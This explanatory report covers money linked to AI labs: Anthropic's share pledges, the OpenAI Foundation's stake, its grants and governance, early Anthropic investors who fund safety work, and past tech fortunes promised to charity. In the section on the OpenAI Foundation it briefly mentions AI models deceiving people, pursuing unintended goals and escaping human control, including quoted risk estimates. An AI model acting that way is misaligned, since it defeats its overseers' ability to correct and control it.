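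UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, described the fund's first announced commitment as $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers. Anthropic had promised this money before the fund existed. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026) reported the pledge in June, four months before the fund was announced, along with a separate $150 million fellowship programme. The money goes through the similarly named Economic Futures Research Fund, which pays outside researchers to test policies that might help people through the economic changes AI brings. In July, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) listed five priorities for the research fund, beginning with how AI affects workers inside firms.

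In October, Anthropic described the $200 million as something it had "already committed" and said that "bolder approaches may be needed", which suggests that it was distinguishing the $200 million from new money. Anthropic could still pay the $200 million with shares from the Public Benefit Fund, but the fund would then be covering an existing promise and adding no new money. Anthropic also gave $50 million to San Francisco in November, and a company representative told TechCrunch that this money did not come from the fund either.

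### Is a fifth of Anthropic really dedicated to the public good?

Anthropic says "roughly 20%" of its shares are dedicated to the public good, but this figure combines shares held by very different parties. The table uses the 30 June count of about 16.9 billion shares, which is also the basis for the fund's 5%.

| Part | Shares | Part of the company | Who has the shares now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Anthropic's subsidiary |
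| Founders' 80% | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | The founders |
| Match reserved for staff gifts | 550 million | 3.2% | Anthropic |
| Staff pledges (estimate) | 242 million | 1.4% | Mostly staff |
| Total | 2.99 billion | 17.6% | |

The total is about 400 million shares short of 20%. Gifts that staff and the company made in earlier years would fill part of the gap. The $541 million match in 2025 would have equaled about 96 million shares at the price implied by that year's buyback, and fewer at the higher prices later in the year. Anthropic's figure is therefore slightly too high.

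The word "dedicated" is harder to defend. David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic had "put 20% of your equity in an LLC", but only the 5% is in an LLC. The founders can withdraw the largest part, Anthropic can take back the second largest, and it owes the match only when staff give. Staff and Anthropic cannot take back the shares that staff gave in August 2026 or those that Anthropic added to them, but these shares come to at most about 0.3% of the company.

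## What does the OpenAI Foundation own, and what has it paid for?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns a little over a fifth of the company. Its shares are probably worth between $250 billion and $275 billion, about as much as all the stock that Anthropic describes as dedicated to the public good. Unlike most of that stock, these shares already belong to a charity. The Foundation has given away less than 1% of them. It has announced more than $130 million for "AI resilience", a programme that includes AI safety, but does not seem to have named any recipients.

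### How the nonprofit came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, published by WTOP.

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, valued the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). That stake was 26% of the company, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

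The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. For that to happen, the shares that were worth $500 billion in October 2025 would have to be worth more than $5 trillion.

In its tax filing for 2025, OpenAI valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which are probably the warrant. A warrant can have a large value in the accounts long before it pays out, because accountants value the chance that it will. The Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the share price rose only ninefold, so $140.2 billion is the better measure of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025.

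The Foundation controls OpenAI through its right to appoint every director and to replace them at any time. This right does not depend on the size of its stake, so the Foundation, like Anthropic's founders, could sell or give away most of its shares and keep its power.

### What is the stake worth now?

The 26% figure dates from before OpenAI sold new shares in 2026, which reduced the Foundation's percentage. OpenAI raised $122 billion that March at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The company was therefore valued at $730 billion before the investment, and existing shareholders kept 730/852, or about 86%, of their earlier percentage. That would leave the Foundation with about 22.3%.

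Investors put another $11 billion into OpenAI in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). This was the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. Raising the full $20 billion would only reduce the Foundation's stake to about 21.9%.

| Date | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's percentage | Value of the stake |
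|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $500bn | 26% | $130bn |
| March 2026 | $852bn | about 22% (estimate) | about $190bn |
| November 2026 | $1.25tn (reported) | about 22% (estimate) | about $275bn |

The estimates are probably a little high, because they leave out new shares OpenAI gives its staff. If those shares had reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, it would be worth $250 billion.

The November price is also less certain than Anthropic's, which is set by daily trading on the stock market. OpenAI had not confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation when The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) appeared. It had first sought to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but lowered its target after gauging investor demand. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June but has since delayed it, so the Foundation cannot sell its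 shares on a public market.

### Does the Foundation have to give the money away?

No law sets a deadline for the Foundation to spend its money. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by Ellen Aprill, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity, which has no minimum payout. Some commentators thought that the restructuring had made it a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year, or nearly $14 billion on a stake of $275 billion. A change of status could also force the Foundation to sell some of its shares, because of the 20% cap on private foundations' business holdings.

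The OpenAI Foundation's shares have more legal protection than those in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because they belong to a charity that two state attorneys general already know well. But the attorneys general would have a much harder case against a charity that was merely slow to give.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, OpenAI has argued that keeping the equity lets the Foundation's giving grow along with the company. This has worked so far. The stake gained roughly $145 billion in the thirteen months after the restructuring, well over a hundred times what the Foundation approved in grants. But the argument assumes that safety work can wait. It would also favour holding the shares in any year when OpenAI was growing, so it doesn't help the Foundation decide when to sell.

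### What has the Foundation promised, and what has it paid?

The Foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for health and AI resilience, which Taylor announced with the restructuring. He gave no time frame and did not divide the money between the two causes. The sum is about 9% of the current value of its stake.

The Foundation did put a date on a second promise, saying in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). In December a spokesperson said that it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). If so, the Foundation approved a year's worth of grants about four months early, though it still has much of the money left to pay.

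The Foundation had never given on this scale before. Its tax return for 2024 lists grants of $7,610,333. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community groups for things like AI literacy and job training for young people. That left almost nothing for AI safety that year.

| Announced | Purpose | Amount | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 208 community groups | $40.5m | No |
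| April 2026 | Alzheimer's and other disease research | $100m | No |
| May 2026 | Workers and the economy | $250m | No |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | more than $130m | Partly |
| June 2026 | More community groups | $9.5m | No |
| September 2026 | Public data for health research | more than $125m | No |
| October 2026 | 163 community groups | $50m | No |
| October 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50m | No |

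The community grants help local organisations use AI or decide whether to use it. The October 2026 recipients include a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable and a legal aid office in California that is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the grants as unrestricted, with recipients free to use any company's products or none.

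The $250 million for workers will go to research on the labour market, help for people losing their jobs, and new ways to share the gains from AI. The Foundation plans to run some of these projects itself, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, so outside groups may receive less than the full amount.

The 2026 rows of the table total about $715 million, so the Foundation has approved at least $285 million that these announcements do not account for. Some of it may be for AI safety.

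The health and AI resilience grants in the table total about $355 million, or 1.4% of the $25 billion the Foundation promised. At that pace, it would need about 70 years to give the full amount. The Foundation is still hiring and will probably speed up, but it would have to give about $2.5 billion a year to finish within a decade.

### How much of the AI resilience money is for AI safety?

In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would share them publicly soon. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, did not name the recipients or give individual amounts. Later that month, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that the money had not yet gone out. On 23 November, none of the ten newest posts on the Foundation's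 website announced an AI resilience grant.

Zaremba did describe the four areas that the money covers:

- Model safety, which includes independent testing of AI models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment. All of this counts as AI safety.
- Biosecurity, such as finding outbreaks early, cleaning indoor air and making protective equipment. The Foundation wants defences that work against any pathogen, whether or not someone used AI to design it.
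- Cybersecurity, mostly for organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves against attackers with AI tools. A smaller part is about threats that much more capable AI might bring.
- The effects of AI on children and teenagers, beginning with research on how it affects their learning and relationships.

If each area received the same amount, model safety would get about $33 million. Counting defences against AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks as AI safety would raise that to about $98 million. The true split could be quite different, since biosecurity equipment can cost far more than research. Manifund's forecast that the Foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 looks high because it is almost twice the whole amount announced for AI resilience. However, the Foundation may have approved more since June.

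The Foundation has a short record of grants that clearly count as AI safety funding. According to Observer (2026), in 2024 it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The two grants were about a quarter of the nonprofit's small budget that year.

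The choice of the word "resilience" may affect how much safety research the programme pays for. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team thought making AI go well depended mainly on solving alignment, but that the Foundation now sees alignment as only part of the problem. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), he said that "there is no way to align fire" or electricity, and that society needs to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable.

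Zaremba has a point about job losses, which could happen even if every model did exactly what its users wanted. The comparison with fire works less well for the risk that people lose control of AI, because fire has no goals and does not hide what it is doing. Zaremba wrote in June that AI models could deceive people or pursue goals their designers never intended. If a very capable model did that, stronger defences elsewhere might not be enough, so alignment research could matter more than its inclusion in one of four areas suggests.

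### The company's own gift to safety research

OpenAI the company also makes gifts from its own funds, not from the Foundation's shares. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant.

The gift brought the project's total to more than £27 million, roughly a fifth of it from OpenAI. Individual grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and expert advice. The research covers fields including cryptography, game theory and economics.

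OpenAI said its money would not influence how the project chooses what to fund, Business Today reported. The arrangement supports this, because the institute uses its existing selection process and the gift pays for more of the proposals that pass. OpenAI could still choose not to give again. The $7.5 million is almost four times as much as the Foundation's two safety grants in 2024.

### Who runs the grant programmes?

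The Foundation has hired people to lead its programmes, but as of June 2026 it had not found an executive director, having announced the search in March. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants for science and health. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, runs a programme that helps nonprofits use AI.

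The health programme has made faster public progress than the AI resilience programme. It has announced two rounds of grants, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes some of the projects in the second, such as open datasets for predicting how the body absorbs new drugs. This may be partly because Trefethen had already run a large grant programme, while Zaremba had spent more than a decade building AI at OpenAI.

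Zaremba knows how frontier models work, and he has publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models. But he is also a founder of OpenAI, whose models some of his grantees would presumably evaluate.

### Do the same people govern the charity and the company?

In June 2026 every OpenAI Foundation director except Zico Kolter also had a vote on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on both boards.

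The Foundation has since added three directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, while Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined only the Foundation's board, in September. That makes eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also vote on the company's board. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) also counted nine people on both boards.

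The Foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits everyone. Watchdog groups doubt it can, because nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. The overlap could also affect grants, since directors who want OpenAI to succeed would decide how much to spend on testing its models and on research that might lead governments to restrict them.

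Taylor has said that the structure gives OpenAI the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation's right to replace the company's directors is a strong formal power, but it offers little protection while the people who would use it are mostly those same directors.

### What did the attorneys general require?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring with oversight conditions, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. Another reader of Christiano's statement quoted part of OpenAI's agreement with California, which keeps the power to block releases with the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors that Kolter chairs. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially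 changing the committee's authority.

The Foundation's power over releases gives it a way to improve safety without spending grant money. One commenter objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company, which this power might not cover.

OpenAI had said a second director would join Kolter as a non-voting observer on the company's board within a year, and Christiano now fills that role. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and works as a technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said he would withdraw, in his government job, from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano said he owns no OpenAI equity.

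His appointment has divided AI safety researchers. One critic resigned from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, partly because he thought joining OpenAI's board would stop Christiano from speaking honestly about AI companies. Others thought it reasonable for some experts to speak less freely in public in exchange for influence inside a powerful institution.

Christiano has so far spoken publicly about his concerns. In his statement he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

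Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on whether OpenAI's wealth goes to charitable causes, but that it matters just as much whether its products serve humanity as its founders intended.

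## Which early investors in the labs already fund safety work?

Some of Anthropic's first investors are also the largest funders of AI safety. They began funding the field before Anthropic existed, with money they made from companies such as Facebook and Skype. Most of their grants still come from that money, because their Anthropic shares became very valuable only recently.

### Who invested in Anthropic in 2021?

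Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. Its announcement also named Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, investor James McClave, and a Swiss nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Manifund, that nonprofit is now called Macroscopic. Four of the five named investors have ties to a current funder of AI safety.

| Investor in 2021 | Safety funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
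|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Eric Schmidt | Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

These four funders supplied about 85% of the safety money that Manifund counted for 2025, and should supply about 64% in 2026. Some of the investors may have sold Anthropic shares since 2021, so the table lists early backers, not current shareholders.

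### What did Moskovitz and Tuna do with their shares?

About a decade ago, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tuna said they had backed both labs "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

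The OpenAI money was a grant, so neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI. It did come with some influence, since Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). The Anthropic money was an investment, so it has produced a return that the couple can give away.

In early 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can no longer profit personally from the shares, although the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's share price rises.

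Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million, as Forbes India did for mid-November 2025. It is probably worth several times that now. Forbes' estimates of the founders' wealth from about the same time imply a price of roughly $15.60 a share. At that price, the couple's stake would have been about 32 million shares, which are worth about $2.7 billion at the IPO price of $83. The figure would be lower if Forbes used a higher share price for Moskovitz than for the founders, or if the nonprofit has sold some of the stock.

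The Associated Press story on KSL described the recipient only as an undisclosed nonprofit, so it is hard to predict when the money will reach grantees. Under the 5% rule, a private foundation would have to pay out about $135 million a year, more than a third of what Coefficient Giving reported for AI safety in 2025, but a public charity could delay its grants.

### How much of Coefficient Giving's budget comes from Anthropic?

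Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014, according to the Associated Press. Smith (2026) reports that the organization is on track to give $2 billion this year and discusses its growth with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

| Year | AI safety | All causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | about $650m (estimate) |
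| 2025 | $351m | over $1bn |
| 2026 | about $1bn (expected) | about $2bn (expected) |

AI safety would rise from about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking to half in two years. Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Some of the groups began very small. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, was a side project run by students when Coefficient made its first grant to it, of $250,000, in 2019. It now trains around 100 people at a time.

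Good Ventures paid for roughly four-fifths of the 2025 total. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists assets of $7.94 billion for 2024, and Forbes India put them at about $10 billion in November 2025. Moskovitz personally had another $11 billion, and the couple had money in donor-advised funds.

These totals combine the Meta shares that the couple still hold with whatever they bought after selling other Meta shares, and with Moskovitz's stake in Asana, the software company he started after Facebook. It is safe to say that Coefficient's budget rests mainly on wealth from Facebook, but the totals can't be used to estimate how far it would fall if Meta's share price dropped.

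The budget depends much less on Anthropic. In November 2025 the Anthropic stake was worth about 2% of the couple's $21 billion. At the IPO price it would be about a tenth, if their other assets have not changed much. The stake may matter even less to Coefficient than that share suggests, because the nonprofit that holds the shares could give to other organisations. Good Ventures could fund grants at the 2026 rate for several years without any money from Anthropic.

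Good Ventures has had trouble giving money away as fast as it comes in. In 2024 it took in $1.51 billion and spent $377 million, according to ProPublica. Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", at which their annual giving would eventually use up their fortune. She said this had let Coefficient take on other donors.

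Anthropic money is more likely to enter Coefficient's budget through those other donors. In October 2025, Coefficient's staff were advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. By May 2026, they were advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a staff member that does not identify the funders. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals making their own choices.

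Coefficient also has reasons to want donors other than Good Ventures, even if they would support the same groups. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures add another. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider excellent, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as those Good Ventures would fund with its next dollar. Coefficient was trying to attract donors when it made that estimate, but the point about matching holds for any group that limits Good Ventures' share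 of its budget in this way.

### What does Jaan Tallinn own, and what has he given?

Tallinn invested in DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, before he led Anthropic's $124 million round. Anthropic did not disclose how much of that money came from him.

FTX's investment in Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much his shares could be worth. The crypto exchange invested $500 million in 2022, shortly before it went bankrupt, for a stake of roughly 8%, according to Smalera (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1*. FTX's administrators sold the stake in 2024 to repay customers. The reported price was $884 million, but that appears to cover only the first and larger of two blocks.

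The buyers paid about $30 a share, and Anthropic has since split each share into ten. FTX's holding would now be about 445 million shares, but only about 2.5% of the company because Anthropic has issued so many new shares. At the IPO price, it would be worth about $37 billion, or about 74 times what FTX paid. Tallinn and the other investors in the 2021 round bought at a lower price than FTX did, so each $10 million he invested should be worth more than $740 million if he kept all of his shares.

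Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies partly to steer them towards safety, but he doubted that this had worked. He thought Anthropic cared more about safety than its competitors did, but was not sure that any company should be building systems like theirs.

His giving before the listing seems to have depended more on cryptocurrency than on lab shares. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge and tied most of it to the price of ether, promising to give each year at least the value of 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price. By his own count he funded about $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, both well above what he had promised. These totals include grants outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so they are not directly comparable with SFF's $35 million in 2025.

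SFF planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, but Manifund now expects more. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the initial funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expects to give about $20 million this year. It uses SFF's method for choosing grants but plans four rounds a year.

Tallinn wants SFF grants to support several policies that could cost Anthropic money, including speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres, and off-switches. An investor who wanted only to protect the value of his shares would be unlikely to fund these. This is reassuring about Tallinn, but he made his fortune before he bought any Anthropic shares, so he may find it easier to risk their value than an employee whose wealth is nearly all in the company.

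### Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences

Macroscopic's Anthropic shares are the clearest case of lab shares meant for charity from the start. The nonprofit itself bought them in 2021, so no donor had to follow through on a pledge, and any gain belongs to the nonprofit. It funds work on preventing AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems, and it also gives to animal welfare. Macroscopic plans to more than triple its giving in 2026. The rise in Anthropic's value could explain much of this increase, but Macroscopic also invests in other companies.

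Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025. Most of its other AI grants support useful applications or faster progress, according to Manifund.

### Have OpenAI staff given away their shares?

OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and the company reportedly let current and former staff donate some shares directly to charity late that year. But how much they gave, and how much of that went to AI safety, is much less clear than for Anthropic's staff.

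Anthropic's S-1 made it possible to estimate how much its staff had pledged, but OpenAI's draft registration document is still confidential. If OpenAI has promised large-scale matching of stock gifts, the public version should show it. Gifts of cash from the October 2025 sale would not appear there, because that money already belonged to the staff.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have few shares in the company to give. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In 2024, he and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. If he still has no equity, that pledge covers wealth from other investments and is little guide to future lab-linked money.

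Google DeepMind staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Millions of other people own the same shares, so a DeepMind researcher's gift of stock to a safety group would be hard to distinguish from any other gift of Alphabet stock. Its value would also depend much less on the success of AI, since Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising.

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded the lab xAI. The gift, like most of the money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, came from a fortune he had made before he owned shares in his own lab.

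## What happened to earlier technology fortunes promised to charity?

Most lab-linked money has been promised but not yet given, and the best guide to whether donors will keep their promises is what earlier donors did. Rich technology founders have often given away large sums, but more slowly than their fortunes grew, and mostly to foundations that they or their families run. Some later chose different recipients. Gifts from investors and drug makers have led to many of the same problems, because they too left charities holding billions of dollars of one company's shares.

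### Do billionaires keep the Giving Pledge?

Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010. Like the Anthropic founders' 80% pledge, it is voluntary, and its organisers do not track who has kept it.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, written for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of their wealth signers had given away. They divided each signer's estimated gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. Of the 57 American individuals and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still alive and still billionaires in 2025. These 32 had given away an average of 17.8%. Among them, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half, with $4.76 billion given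 and $2.93 billion left.

Signers can also keep the pledge through their wills, so those who have died are a better test of whether signers keep it. Eight of the 22 gave away at least half of their wealth, and the average was 43%, though some estates were still unsettled. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his whole fortune, $8 billion, before he died.

Many living signers fell behind because their wealth grew so fast. The combined fortune of the 32 almost quadrupled between 2010 and 2025.

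The Institute's method understates how much early donors have given, because it counts gifts at their value when made but remaining wealth at today's prices. By this method, Buffett had given away about a quarter of his fortune. Mint's *Warren Buffett gives us a preview of his will* reports that by June 2024 he had parted with more than half of his shares in Berkshire Hathaway, the company he ran. If an Anthropic founder kept her promise by giving away 80% of her shares soon after the listing, and the price then rose fivefold, the method would put her at 44%. The group of 32 also leaves out seven signers who are no longer billionaires, largely because they gave so much away.

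The method is generous in that it counts money as given once it reaches a donor's own foundation, and about 80% of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers have given went to private foundations. The living signers' foundations spend faster than most, with a median payout of 9.2% of assets in 2023. The median in 2024 was 5.1% among the 144 American private foundations with more than $1 billion, according to *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026). If one Anthropic founder put $16 billion of shares into a foundation, it would grant about $1.5 billion in the first year at the higher rate and about $0.8 billion at the lower one.

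Donor-advised funds, which Anthropic's staff are likely to use, appear to pay out faster. Four of the largest providers held an average of $6.84 in assets for every $1 they paid out in 2025. That is a payout rate of almost 15%, though the Institute presents it as hoarding. But the average includes accounts that pay out nothing.

Buffett, Gates and French Gates gave about $113 billion, more than half of what all the 2010 signers of the Giving Pledge gave.

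Signing the Giving Pledge seems to be a weak guide to what a person will do. Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate that the investor George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, who did. Some signers have also backed away. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that the pledge letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, has disappeared, and that the investor Peter Thiel has been warning conservatives that the pledge could send their money to left-wing nonprofits. AI safety has become a political issue too, so an Anthropic employee could turn against a cause she favoured when she pledged.

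### Can the Gates Foundation spend its money by 2045?

Gates and French Gates have given about $58 billion to charity, almost all of it to the foundation they set up together. In May 2025 Gates promised the foundation about $107 billion more in stock over 20 years and said it would then close. The foundation already had about $75 billion, so it would have roughly $182 billion to spend by 2045. It plans to give $9 billion to $10 billion a year.

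Collins and colleagues doubt that the foundation's planned spending is enough to finish on time, because its money will keep growing. American foundations earned about 7.2% a year on their investments over the five years to 2025. At that rate, $182 billion would earn about $13 billion in the first year, more than the foundation plans to spend. It would have to give away about $17 billion a year to finish on time. Lower returns would make the target easier to meet, and the foundation could also raise its spending later.

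The closing date still matters because it forces the foundation to deal with this problem. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has announced a closing date, and shares in a fast-growing AI company could rise much more than 7% a year.

### Why did Warren Buffett's money go elsewhere?

In 2006 Buffett set aside $36 billion of Berkshire Hathaway stock for the Gates Foundation, about 83% of his wealth at the time. He would give 5% of the remaining shares each year. The foundation had to spend each gift in full the following year, on top of the minimum the law required, so it could not add the money to its endowment.

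By 2025 the foundation had received more than $47 billion, well above the original $36 billion, because Berkshire's share price had risen. But 20 yearly gifts of 5% of the remaining shares add up to only about 64% of the block, so the other 36% depended on Buffett's later decisions.

Warren Buffett told the Gateses in a 2006 letter that a new will would continue the gifts after his death, according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Dies at 96*. He later changed his will several times. In June 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that "the Gates Foundation has no money coming after my death", and that he had settled on a new plan after seeing how his children had matured.

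Warren Buffett had pledged to give to the Gates Foundation throughout his lifetime, but he stopped in 2026. In June he postponed his summer gift until the foundation finished reviewing its ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026). In July he left the foundation out of his giving. Buffett called Bill Gates's association with Epstein "distasteful" but said it had not driven his decision.

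Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. He had directed his three children to give away the rest of his fortune, more than $156 billion, by the end of 2034, as the Associated Press reported on WSOC-TV. The children must agree unanimously on where it goes. To meet that deadline, they would need to give about $19.5 billion a year, but their foundations had given away only a little over $15 billion in more than 20 years.

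The deadline may be looser than it sounds. In a July statement published by Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett said that his remaining shares would be "donated to the four foundations one way or the other" by the end of 2034. If his will uses similar terms, the children could meet the deadline by moving the shares into these foundations, which are the family's own and could then take many more years to spend the money.

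Buffett gave away about as much as he had promised, but the Gates Foundation lost more than a third of the shares he had set aside for it. AI safety groups have much weaker claims on the wealth of Anthropic's founders, because the founders have named no recipients, while Buffett's public letter named the Gates Foundation and included a formula. The founders are also decades younger than Buffett was in 2006, so they have longer to change their minds.

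### What happens when a foundation keeps one company's shares?

David Packard co-founded the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. Before he died in 1996, he wrote to the trustees of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, encouraging them to keep its Hewlett-Packard stock. They did, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). In 1998 his estate gave the foundation another $6.2 billion of shares, and by 1999 the foundation had $13.1 billion.

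Technology shares then crashed. Packard's assets fell to $9.8 billion in 2000, $6.2 billion in 2001 and $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, a loss of 63% in three years. The foundation cut its grants budget by $416.3 million, about two-thirds, and laid off 60 of its 160 staff.

To protect the groups it funded, Packard honoured the multiyear grants it had already made, set aside at least $20 million for groups losing its support, and planned to pay out 8.6% of its assets in 2003, well above the legal minimum. Even so, some groups lost most or all of their funding. Grants to arts organisations fell from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million in 2003, and a nine-year effort to improve science teaching at 30 tribal colleges ended.

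The foundation cut some grants more than others. It kept a $230 million commitment to the children's hospital named after Lucile Packard, and gave $32 million to an ocean research institute that David Packard had founded. A consultant who had worked with the foundation complained that it was standing by the family's commitments and cutting more strategic grants too deeply. Small safety groups could face the same problem if lab shares fall and donors protect the projects they feel closest to.

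The trustees did not decide to halve their holdings in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent until the summer of 2002, after most of the loss. The foundation's chief financial officer defended the record, saying "We had a great run," by which he meant that charities had also gained when the shares soared. That is fair, but the charities that had expanded during the rise still had staff and programmes to pay for when the shares fell.

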